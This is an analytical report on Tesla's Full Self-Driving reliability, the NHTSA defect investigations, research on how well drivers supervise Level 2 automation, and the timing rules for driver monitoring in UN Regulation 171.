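The public tests of Tesla's system from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe individual faults. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* mentions tests in Belgium and Denmark in which the cars had trouble with speed limits and road signs, and one case of a car driving onto a cycle path in Copenhagen. Soon after version 14 came out, Electrek reported sudden braking, speeding and reactions to things that weren't there. When NHTSA opened its investigation into traffic violations, it cited articles from *MotorTrend*, *Business Insider* and *Forbes*. Such tests are good evidence that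 a fault exists, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how often faults occur, partly because reporters have more to write about when the car does something alarming.

Few testers could now drive enough miles to measure the rate. If version 14 needs a critical intervention every 1,950 miles, a 1,000-mile test has a 60 percent chance of finding none. Estimating the rate to within about 20 percent requires about 96 interventions, or roughly 187,000 miles. Road tests worked better when the software failed every few dozen miles. They remain useful for studying particular hazards, such as unusual junctions that a tester can drive through repeatedly.

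### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Ranking Nuro's 646 miles, Tesla's 1,950 and Waymo's 19,234 against one another would mean very little, because the distances were recorded under different rules and driving conditions. A safety driver's takeover for a failed sensor on an empty street counts in California, but a Tesla volunteer might well call the same event non-critical. California's figures come from trained employees in test vehicles, while the tracker's come from enthusiasts who choose when and where to use the system and drive many of their miles on highways.

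Comparing one system's results over time is safer if the definition, the roads and the drivers stay roughly the same, so the change from version 13 to version 14 on the tracker is informative despite its flaws. Neither source provides the data needed to work out from that change how the system compares with Waymo.

### The 25-fold claim for version 15

Tesla made three different claims when it released version 15 of FSD (Supervised) on 21 November 2026. In its announcement, it promised "25x better handling of safety critical cases". In the release notes, it said that a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images, had improved the critical intervention rate by the same factor. Duan, the Tesla engineer, called version 15 "25x safer" than version 14 across the fleet. An improvement in handling difficult cases, in the intervention rate or in safety does not imply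 an equal improvement in the other two.

Suppose Tesla tested the software on a library of known hard cases, and that such cases account for 80 percent of critical interventions on real roads. If failures in those cases fell 25-fold and other failures stayed the same, 100 interventions would become about 23, a little over a fourfold improvement. Tesla has not said whether it used such a library, test vehicles or customers' cars.

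Tesla has not defined a critical intervention either. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla also left out the baseline. Duan's comparison with "v14" narrows the baseline only a little, because Tesla issued many builds of version 14 over about a year. Roth uses 1,051 miles per critical disengagement for one build and 1,950 for version 14 as a whole, so a 25-fold gain over that build would be about a 13-fold gain over version 14 as a whole. Tesla gave no mileage, number of cars, mix of roads or margin of error. When it made the claim, only a first wave of customers was receiving the software.

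The update also relaxed the cabin camera's attention monitoring in the faster driving profiles. If drivers using those profiles watch the road less, they may intervene less often even if the software is no better. A fair comparison would have to hold driver monitoring constant or judge the errors from recordings.

Tesla's factor of 25 happens to be close to the 24.6-fold improvement that Roth estimated version 14 needed to reach the level at which Waymo had removed its safety drivers, about 48,000 miles per critical disengagement. He projected that the software would reach that level around 2031. Multiplying his figure for version 14 by 25 would suggest that version 15 reached it five years early, but this calculation combines Waymo's disengagements, volunteers' judgements and Tesla's undisclosed definition. Roth's threshold is also questionable because he scaled up 30,000 city miles by the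 share of city driving on the tracker, which assumes that highway driving causes no disengagements.

A large improvement is plausible, given the gain from version 13 to version 14, and Tesla could easily document it after a wide release. At 48,750 miles per critical intervention, estimating the rate to within about 20 percent requires 4.7 million miles of driving. Early in 2026, Tesla's customers were driving more than that with the system every six hours. Until Tesla publishes its definition and counts, nobody outside the company can tell whether 25 is the right number.

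### Two American defect investigations

NHTSA's investigations describe how the software fails, which intervention rates do not show. The agency opened one of them, PE25012, in October 2025 to examine traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents among an estimated 2.88 million vehicles, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

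Six of the crash reports that manufacturers must file with the agency describe a Tesla that ran a red light and collided with another vehicle, and four of those crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. This makes the failure awkward to supervise, because a driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has good reason to relax. Several red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to the agency that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action on that junction, but this doesn't establish that the software handles similar junctions elsewhere.

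Other cars entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs. Some drove straight ahead from a turn-only lane. NHTSA noted that a few appeared to move into an opposing lane with little warning or chance for the driver to intervene, and it is examining whether such moves are too sudden for driver supervision to work at all.

Of the 58 incidents, 44 came from owners' complaints, and only three of those involved a crash. The other 14 came from manufacturers' reports and the press, and 11 of them were crashes. Complaints therefore show some of the failures that drivers caught or survived by luck, while the mandatory reports contain almost none. Neither source can provide a rate, since most owners who brake for a red light that the car was about to run will never report it to the government. By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 manufacturers'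 reports and four media reports that might be relevant. An October 2026 timeline in Digital Trends (2026) shows no upgrade or closure of the case.

EA26002 is an NHTSA investigation into what happens when Tesla's cameras can't see well. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and added software that should recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the view and alert the driver. If that software fails, the driver gets no warning. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the case began in October 2024 with four crashes, one of which had killed a pedestrian. NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, and it now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

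NHTSA counts nine crashes, including the fatal one, and Just Auto reports that the agency is examining six more. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. There may be others, because Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

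The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, the number of times the software failed to recognise poor visibility, and the time between recognition, warning and disengagement. It also asked why Tesla changed one degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. With the answers, the agency could calculate something close to a failure rate instead of only listing crashes. Outsiders may never see those answers. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

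### Tesla's Robotaxi record

In a driverless ride, nobody in the car is there to prevent a crash, although remote staff may still help. Crash data from Tesla's Robotaxi service should therefore measure the system's reliability more directly than data from its customers' cars, provided that rides with a monitor on board are counted separately.

Tesla's early ride-hailing trips had human monitors. In April 2025, according to Land Line, Tesla said its employees had completed more than 1,500 trips and 15,000 miles in a ride-hailing trial that used FSD (Supervised). When version 14 of FSD came out that October, Electrek wrote that the Austin robotaxis still required supervision, as customers' cars did. Any crash count from these rides omits the crashes that the monitors prevented.

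The Cybercab, a two-seat Tesla without a conventional steering wheel or pedals, belongs in the other group. A small number began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A month later the agency began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs and Model Ys, exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, but it covers only incidents from the petition and the agency's own complaints, so it doesn't establish that there were no crashes. Neither document gives the miles driven without a monitor, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate for driverless rides.

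Waymo's crash rate is usable for comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found 64 crashes serious enough for the police to record in about 50 million driverless miles, or one per 780,000 miles. IIHS judged which reported crashes met that threshold, included any in which an airbag deployed, and kept supervised driving separate. A Tesla figure would be comparable only if it used the same threshold and also separated supervised from driverless miles, and even then the streets would differ.

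Changing the definition of a crash can change a single company's result tenfold. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* gives Waymo 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips in California in late 2025. If the average trip were five miles long, that would be one collision per 70,000 miles. The rate is presumably this high because the filings include many minor bumps. Under the insurance institute's definition, Tesla would need about 2.3 million driverless miles without a police-reportable crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no worse than Waymo's.

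## How well people supervise a car that usually drives well

How often drivers miss the car's errors is harder to measure than how often the software fails, because an error that neither the car nor the driver detects is not logged or reported. Researchers therefore stage failures on test tracks and in simulators, where they know exactly when the car went wrong, or record ordinary drives and study how drivers behave.

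### Where the seconds go

To correct a silent failure, a driver has to see the hazard, realise that the car will not respond to it, decide what to do, and move their hands or feet. Someone driving manually does not have to judge whether the car will respond.

Drivers respond later to a hazard if they are looking elsewhere. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies by the National Centre for Social Research, describes a simulator experiment in which people using a Level 2 system spent more time looking at billboards and were more likely to recognise them afterwards. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 27 metres during a two-second glance, which is nearly the distance it needs to stop gently.

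A driver who sees a stopped car ahead has good reason to wait for the automation to brake, since it has probably braked for every other stopped car that week. This wait seems to account for much of the delay in responding. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that people made their first useful manoeuvre significantly later with the automation on, and had less time left before a collision. Most drivers acted ahead of the hazard when they drove by hand. The study also found a single difference in how soon people first looked at a hazard, which it reports as a possible false positive.

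Drivers also take longer to decide what to do, because they may not have been planning anything. In a British simulator study that the Department for Transport cites, drivers changing lanes took longer to switch on the indicator under Level 2 automation than when driving manually. The researchers thought the drivers needed the extra time to check both the system and the traffic.

The last delay is the time it takes the driver to move a foot to the brake and the car to slow down. In an on-road study of 30 drivers, also in the review, people kept a foot on or above the accelerator for about two-thirds of the time that adaptive cruise control was on. They moved their feet away more as the drive went on, and a driver whose foot has moved away has further to move it before braking.

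### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, showed that people can look straight at a hazard and still fail to avoid it. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid.

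The researchers had explained the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility, and reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Of the 76 drivers counted in the crash rate, 21 (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample this small, the rate for similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 percent.

Victor and colleagues call the cause an *expectation mismatch*, in which the driver sees the object but wrongly expects the car to deal with it. They conclude that supervision depends partly on understanding that action is needed, which neither a gaze tracker nor a sensor in the wheel can detect. They advise designers either not to rely on the driver at all or to make it unmistakable that the driver must stay active.

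The experiment's great strength is that the failure came as a surprise after half an hour of good driving in a real car. But the 28 percent figure needs careful interpretation, because an obstacle that appears from behind another vehicle is among the hardest hazards to avoid, and some people driving by hand would presumably have hit it too. Some drivers may also have judged that a garbage bag was not worth a swerve. The result therefore shows that watching the road isn't enough, but it can't be used to estimate how often drivers miss failures in general.

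### Vigilance and trust

Expectation mismatch concerns a single moment. Two slower processes make it more likely that a driver will be unprepared when that moment comes.

*Vigilance decline* is a gradual loss of the ability to detect rare events. In one simulator study in the Department for Transport review, drivers had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely from those that had stopped dangerously. They became worse at this during an automated drive, and towards the end they increasingly reported hazards that weren't there. When people drove manually, these false alarms became rarer over the drive. In another simulator study, automation had no effect on how alert people said they felt. The results may differ only because the experiments did, but it is also possible that drivers don't notice their own decline.

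Tiredness can make supervision worse. A study on a Swedish motorway found that automation made drivers sleepier mainly at night and had little or no effect on fatigue during the day. Having less to do made drivers more tired if they were tired already.

*Miscalibrated trust* is trust that doesn't match what the system can do. The review found that people generally trusted Level 2 systems more as they gained experience. In a Chinese survey of Tesla owners and non-owners, people who trusted Autopilot more and understood it less were more likely to say they would read, watch a video or use a phone with it on. Experience can also correct trust. After driving a Level 2 car on real roads, participants in a 2018 study trusted it less to handle rain, night driving or a deer in the road, although not all of them had encountered those situations.

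Drivers probably adjust their trust best when the car's weaknesses are easy to notice. If a car brakes too late at every second roundabout, its owner soon learns to be careful at roundabouts. But owners learn very little about a critical failure that happens once in 5,000 miles, so they trust the car too much, even though their trust is reasonable given what they have experienced.

The Department for Transport review finds overall that people using Level 2 systems pay less attention, monitor less and are less aware of the situation than people driving manually. The evidence on mental workload and on how engaged drivers feel is mixed. Because most of the research concerns simpler systems, the review warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on it when they regulate newer systems that start manoeuvres by themselves.

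### Silent failures in simulators

Much of the older research on takeovers measures how people respond to an alert. Two simulator studies from 2026 left the alert out.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who owned or were familiar with cars with driving automation. Each drove a loop through a simulated city in which the automation failed six times without warning. In three of these events the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, such as a parked vehicle in front of a pedestrian. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. The researchers counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal past a tenth of its travel.

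Drivers did not take over in 14.5 percent of the events. When they did, an average of only 1.1 seconds remained before the collision, despite the long warning from the scene itself. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 15 metres in that time, slightly more than it needs to stop under hard braking. A takeover at the average time would therefore have been just early enough, but many later ones would have been too late. The simulator paused as soon as the driver reacted and skipped the rest of the event, so a "successful" takeover in this study means only that the driver began to act.

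In the study's statistical model, the odds of a driver taking over were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times lower for hidden hazards than for visible ones. The reasons are less clear, because the paper gives lower self-reported awareness at night in its results but higher awareness in its discussion.

The 14.5 percent miss rate is also uncertain because the results table covers only 218 of the 288 events (48 drivers with six failures each). The rate for all 288 could be anywhere from 11 percent, if drivers took over in all of the other 70, to 35 percent, if they took over in none. Three-quarters of the drivers also had help from a display projected onto the road ahead, which outlined the objects the car had detected, drew its planned path, or did both.

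In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied how steering design affects a driver's correction of the car. Their 24 participants, from the student and research community in Delft, wore a virtual-reality headset and overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road. The car held 50 kilometres per hour, and the participants had no pedals. In each of eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

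In half of these trials the driver and the automation both pushed on the wheel all the time, an arrangement called *haptic shared control*. In the other half the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, which is closer to how many cars work. People reacted sooner under shared control, used less force and kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist. Part of the difference in reaction time may be due to the researchers defining the start of a reaction differently in the two modes.

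Drivers who reacted later also tended to say they had more control over the car. George and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that a late correction has to be bigger, which may make drivers feel more in charge. If this holds outside the simulator, drivers' sense of control is a poor guide to how well they supervise.

Neither experiment can show how people respond to a failure they have no reason to expect. George and colleagues told participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it then put the car on course to hit a motorcyclist in every trial of about 100 seconds, so drivers had reason to look for the next failure. Wang and colleagues gave each driver a practice failure beforehand. By contrast, the Tesla volunteers whose data Roth analysed recorded one critical disengagement in about 1,950 miles, or 65 hours at 30 miles per hour.

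Forewarning should make the simulated miss rates too low. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so people may take risks there that they would avoid on a road, which would make the rates too high. It's hard to say which effect is larger, so comparisons within each experiment, such as night against day, are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

### Takeovers on real roads

On real roads the failures are genuine, but nobody knows when they will happen. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems, covering 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and is centred on the moment the system switched off. About two-thirds show a carmaker's own system. Most of the others show openpilot, an open-source driving system that owners can add to their cars.

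The researchers excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes, red lights and similar planned manoeuvres, leaving 6,206 takeovers. In 65.6 percent of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, typically less than a tenth of a second before. The switch-off therefore does not reliably show that the danger is over. Of 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, 78.5 percent came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

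Closeness here means *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed. This can keep falling even while the driver brakes well. If *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, the time to collision starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

c² / s

At a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. The driver must brake at 4 metres per second squared to keep that time from falling, but steady braking at 2 metres per second squared is enough to avoid the crash. The 78.5 percent therefore means that a driver needs some margin left when reacting, not that most drivers reacted too late. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

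Some drivers who took over had little time to avoid a collision. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that in 323 the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40 percent of those, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In 97 cases, the vehicle was visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. These may be silent failures that a driver caught, although the recordings don't establish which part of the system was at fault.

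The clips also suggest that supervisors may intervene when the car departs from what they would do themselves. The researchers fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then compared it with what the automation had done just before. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model driver would have. This fits the idea of a driver who reads the road independently. The effect was modest, and adding it to a statistical model only slightly improved the prediction of takeovers.

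None of this yields a miss rate, because the clips show only the occasions on which somebody took over.

### Does better automation make supervision worse?

Engineers use the term *irony of automation* for the idea that the better a system works, the less attention people pay to it and the less able they are to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983, and critics of partial automation often treat it as settled.

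The best evidence comes from experienced users of these systems. A 20-month study of everyday driving, cited in the Department for Transport review, found that they were nearly twice as likely to do something else, such as use a phone, with Level 2 on as when driving manually. In another on-road study, experienced users looked down and towards the centre console immediately after switching the system on. However, drivers choose when to use automation. Someone who switches it on for an empty highway, or because a message has just arrived, would look more distracted with it on even if the automation had no effect.

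Other studies have found that drivers stay attentive. Tesla owners in one study of everyday driving kept their eyes on the road 89 percent of the time with Autopilot on. Several on-road experiments, some of which measured brain activity, found people just as engaged with automation as in manual driving. But the participants in those experiments had never used the automation before, and the novelty may have kept them alert. Novelty is a less likely explanation for the owners' 89 percent, but watching the road may not be enough, since the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' experiment were also watching it.

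Critics usually make a claim about reliability, but these studies mostly compare automation with manual driving, or new users with experienced ones. A direct test would give similar drivers two systems that fail at very different rates, let them get used to the cars over months, and then stage the same surprise for everyone. Without such a test, I think the evidence supports a narrower claim, that people pay less attention as they get used to a system that rarely causes problems. We don't know how much further their attention would fall if the system became ten times more reliable.

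Even if supervision gets worse, crashes need not become more frequent. If drivers already missed 28 percent of failures, as they did on the test track, their miss rate could rise at most 3.6-fold, because it can't exceed 100 percent. If the software then failed a tenth as often, uncaught failures would still fall by nearly two-thirds. A decline in supervision is more dangerous when drivers start out as good supervisors. Their miss rate could rise from 1 percent to the test track's 28 percent, which would more than cancel the same improvement in the software.

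### What reminders restore

In Victor and colleagues' experiment, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, which matters because a driver who is reading a message can't respond to a hazard. But the 21 crashes happened despite the reminders, so the reminders did not always make drivers ready to act.

Drivers also learn what the check measures. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports accounts from Tesla users. One driver, busy with music or a phone call, "forgot to do the nudging", meaning the small push on the wheel that shows somebody is holding it. The car beeped and then switched the automation off. Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Both describe having to satisfy a sensor, which a person can do well while thinking about something else.

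*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises interviews with 103 Tesla users, who said that drivers could easily get around the hands-on-wheel check or misunderstand it. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others didn't know the system's limits. IIHS has reported that people new to Autopilot learned the timing of its reminders over several weeks and responded to them before they escalated. A count of warnings can't show whether these drivers had become more attentive or only better at timing their responses.

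Measures aimed at improving the driver's understanding may help more. In a simulator study by Wang and colleagues, drivers who saw outlines around the objects the car had detected reported better awareness of the situation, and drivers with better awareness took over more often. An alert driver who sees no outline around an object can tell that the car may not stop for it. Displays of the planned path mainly raised drivers' trust, which may not help them supervise a failing system. The effect on takeovers was indirect, and the study found no significant difference in takeover success between the displays.

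Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study of 26 professional safety drivers in test vehicles who steered, braked or took over before they knew whether the car would make a mistake. They did not have to wait to see how the car would respond, but they often intervened unnecessarily. An employee on a test route can accept this more easily than an owner who paid for the car to do the driving.

### The miss rate in numbers

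Two of the studies give a figure that resembles a miss rate. The table sets them beside the rough estimate from Tesla volunteers' data.

| Evidence | What counts as a miss | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues, test track | Hitting a suddenly revealed object | 28% (21 of 76 drivers) |
| Wang and colleagues, simulator | Not starting to brake or steer | 14.5% of recorded events |
| Tesla volunteers' data, combined with Tesla's crash rate | Not preventing a major crash | About 4%, if one critical failure in 100 would have caused one |

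These rates are far above the 0.76 percent at which the hypothetical car with a critical failure every 5,000 miles would match the benchmark driver. If every missed failure ended in a major collision, a 28 percent miss rate would give that car about 37 times as many major collisions as the benchmark driver.

Tesla's data suggest that the test-track rate does not apply directly to ordinary driving. If owners missed 28 percent of critical failures, the intervention and crash rates Roth used imply that only about one missed failure in 1,000 could have led to a major crash. Either almost all missed failures are harmless, or owners catch a much larger share than drivers on the track did. Both are probably true to some extent, because the staged hazards were sudden, while many real errors develop slowly or happen on an empty road.

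When researchers stage sudden, dangerous failures, drivers appear to miss roughly one in seven to one in four. Nobody has measured the rate for the failures that owners actually meet. That rate could be well below 1 percent for a slow drift out of the lane and well above 28 percent for a hidden pedestrian at night.

Measuring a low miss rate directly would take a large study. To show with 95 percent confidence that drivers miss fewer than 1 percent of failures, researchers would have to stage about 300 surprise failures without a single miss. Each would need a different driver, because a driver is only properly surprised once, and every driver would first need time to get used to the car. On public roads, a car that fails critically once in 1,950 miles would have to be driven about 585,000 miles to produce 300 failures, and one that fails once in 50,000 miles would have to be driven 15 million.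 Researchers would also have to search the recordings for failures that the driver didn't notice and the car didn't detect.

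## Designing and testing driver monitoring

A driver monitoring system measures signs that usually accompany good supervision, such as a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road, and responds when they disappear. It relies on these signs because a car can't measure whether its driver would catch the next failure.

### What each sensor measures and misses

A *torque sensor* in the steering column measures how hard the driver twists the wheel, and the software treats small, irregular forces as evidence of a hand. On a long straight road, a relaxed hand may exert almost no force, so the car may warn an attentive driver for holding the wheel too gently. *Touch sensing* avoids this problem by detecting the change in electrical capacitance when a hand touches the rim, although thick gloves can weaken the signal. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking, so a driver who holds the wheel firmly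 with one hand and reads a phone in the other can pass both checks.

A camera facing the driver can estimate head pose, gaze and eyelid closure. *Head pose* is the direction in which the face points. A camera can measure it even when the eyes are hidden, but people can read a phone in their lap while barely moving their heads. To measure *gaze*, most systems light the face with infrared, which the driver can't see, and calculate where the eyes are pointing from the pupils and the reflections on the corneas. With an error of a few degrees, a system can confuse the road just ahead with the top of a dashboard screen.

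*Eyelid closure* is mainly a sign of sleepiness. A common measure is the share of time the lids cover at least 80 percent of the pupils. This picks up long, slow blinks, but tired drivers can lose track of traffic well before their eyes start to close. Someone glancing down at the speedometer can also appear to have half-closed eyes.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rule for Level 2 systems, requires cars to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Gaze is the main measure of visual attention, but the system may use head posture when the camera can't determine gaze or when head posture reveals inattention sooner. The manufacturer specifies which areas are relevant to driving, such as the windscreen and mirrors, but must not include the dashboard or the instrument panel. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, had proposed that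 exclusion, as its automation specialist Mütze explains in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2024). Touchscreens now mix driving information with music and apps, so a system that counted any look at the screen as attention to driving would miss one of the most common distractions.

### Eyes on the road and attention to the road

UNECE defines inattention, which it calls "driver disengagement", as the driver's current inability to perceive, plan, decide and intervene safely. It requires the car to detect only hands that are off the wheel or a gaze that is off the road. In the regulation's introduction, UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A gaze monitor would presumably have classed the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment as attentive, because they were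 looking at the obstacle.

A better target for a monitor would be *driver readiness*, the concept behind ISO/TS 5283-1:2025, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. Readiness is how well a driver could step in at a given moment. It depends on what the driver has seen and understood, how tired they are, where their hands and feet are, and how demanding the traffic is. A driver holding a sandwich may be ready enough for an empty highway but not for a busy junction. Gaze and hand position are only part of readiness, and no sensor in the car measures whether the driver expects to have to act.

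The first set of amendments to UN Regulation 171 (the 01 series) adds some checks that come closer to measuring readiness. In the text printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel must warn them if their gaze has not moved for a significant time, since people who are watching traffic move their eyes. Before a manoeuvre that the system proposes and the driver confirms, the car must detect that the driver has looked in the directions the manoeuvre calls for. The system may not start a manoeuvre of its own within seven seconds of telling the driver to watch the road. These checks should detect some blank stares and hasty confirmations, but they would not have detected the problem with those test-track drivers.

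### From the first glance to the lockout

The control software repeatedly classifies the driver's state from the sensor readings. When the state changes from attentive to inattentive, the software starts a timer, which resets if the driver looks back at the road for long enough. Otherwise, the car warns the driver, strengthens the warning, and eventually brings itself to a stop. Repeated or prolonged inattention leads to a lockout.

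UN Regulation 171 sets a maximum time for each step in a car's response to an inattentive driver when the car is travelling above 10 kilometres per hour. A driver who looks away receives an *eyes-on request*, usually a visual message combined with a sound or vibration. The car then intensifies the request before issuing a *direct control alert*, which tells the driver to take over the steering immediately. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins what UNECE calls a driver unavailability response and brings itself to a stop.

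Suppose a driver on a highway at 130 kilometres per hour, or 36 metres a second, starts reading a message and never looks up. The table gives the latest moment at which each step may begin, for a hands-on system and for a hands-free system under the 01 series.

| Step | Hands-on | Distance travelled | Hands-free | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes-on request | 5 s | 181 m | 3.5 s | 126 m |
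| Stronger request | 8 s | 289 m | 6.5 s | 235 m |
| Direct control alert | 13 s | 469 m | 11.5 s | 415 m |
| Controlled stop begins | 18 s | 650 m | 16.5 s | 596 m |

If the car then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 18 seconds and 326 metres to stop. In either mode, it stops more than 900 metres after the driver last saw the road.

The sequence works well for a driver who has fallen ill or asleep while the automation is driving correctly, but it gives much less protection against a silent failure. If the software has missed a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead when the driver looks down, a car with a hands-on system that uses the full five seconds would hit the lorry before giving any warning. A hands-free system would warn the driver 24 metres, or two-thirds of a second, before the impact. Manufacturers may warn sooner than the regulation requires, and may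 go straight to a stronger warning.

A hands-on system must also time how long the driver's hands are off the wheel. It must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. A stronger prompt with sound or vibration follows within another ten seconds. This is much stricter than the older international steering rule, UN Regulation 79, which did not require cars to check the driver's eyes. Mütze describes its sequence as a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, a red warning with sound after 30, and deactivation another 30 seconds later. A car at 120 kilometres per hour travels two kilometres in that full minute. Deactivation was a poor last step because it switched off the steering assistance for a driver who had just ignored 45 seconds of warnings.

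Drivers sometimes defeat monitors deliberately, and UNECE requires manufacturers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### What the amendments changed and which are in force

UNECE updates the regulation through numbered series of amendments, each of which is essentially a new edition for new approvals. The original text took effect on 22 September 2024. The United Nations (2025) announced that the 01 series had become binding on 26 September 2025, after no country applying the regulation had objected within six months. The United States and Canada do not apply the regulation.

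| Provision | Original text | 01 series |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free driving | Not provided for | On highways, up to 130 km/h |
| First eyes-on request | After 5 s | After 5 s; in hands-free driving, falls from 5 s at 60 km/h to 3.5 s at 130 km/h |
| Looking away again after a request | Manufacturer's own strategy | Immediate new request if the driver looks away for 1 s within the next 2 s |
| Manoeuvres started by the system | Left for later | On highways, and not while the car allows hands-free driving |
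| Lockout | For the rest of the drive, at the latest after a second driver unavailability response | For at least 30 minutes, after a single such response or repeated strong warnings |

The original text required a lockout only after a driver had twice ignored every warning until the car began to stop itself. The 01 series requires one after a single such episode, after two direct control alerts caused by prolonged inattention, or after three strengthened requests within 30 minutes. The manufacturer must also set a limit on ordinary warnings and justify it to the authority that approves the car. The lockout may be shorter on a long journey, since 30 minutes of driving can be much less than the rest of the day. The car must also ask the locked-out driver to read the information material about the system.

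The 02 series lets cars do more. According to *UN R171* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, it covers manoeuvres that the system starts away from highways or while the driver's hands are off the wheel, along with stronger monitoring and warnings. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) states that a car may overtake without the driver's confirmation, and that the driver's hands may be off the wheel on highways but must be on it everywhere else, including in cities.

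UNECE's member countries adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), but a series does not come into force immediately on adoption. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) lists a provisional start date of 2 October for amendments adopted in March 2026. A similar delay would bring the 02 series into force around January 2027, so manufacturers could probably not yet use it for new approvals in late 2026.

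The earlier texts are still changing too. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), UNECE's working party on automated vehicles sent further supplements to the original text and the 01 series to a vote in November 2026. The supplements include changes to the original text's rules on visual inattention and lockout (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### How long a driver may look away

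Mütze argues that five seconds is far too long. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues, which found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He wanted a limit of 3.5 seconds, or preferably two. He also disputes the origin of the five-second figure. The European Union's rule for distraction warnings, which also covers cars driven by hand, requires a warning after 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 kilometres per hour and allows another 1.5 seconds in exceptional situations. By his account, the drafters of UN Regulation 171 added the two together, so the extra time meant for exceptional situations became part of the normal limit.

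The 2006 result may not apply exactly to Level 2 cars. A manually driven car can drift or close on the traffic ahead during a long glance, whereas a Level 2 car usually keeps its lane and distance. But people are more likely to look away when the automation is on, so a warning limit that is tolerable for occasional glances may be too loose for frequent ones. No published comparison establishes how crash rates in Level 2 cars change with the warning limit.

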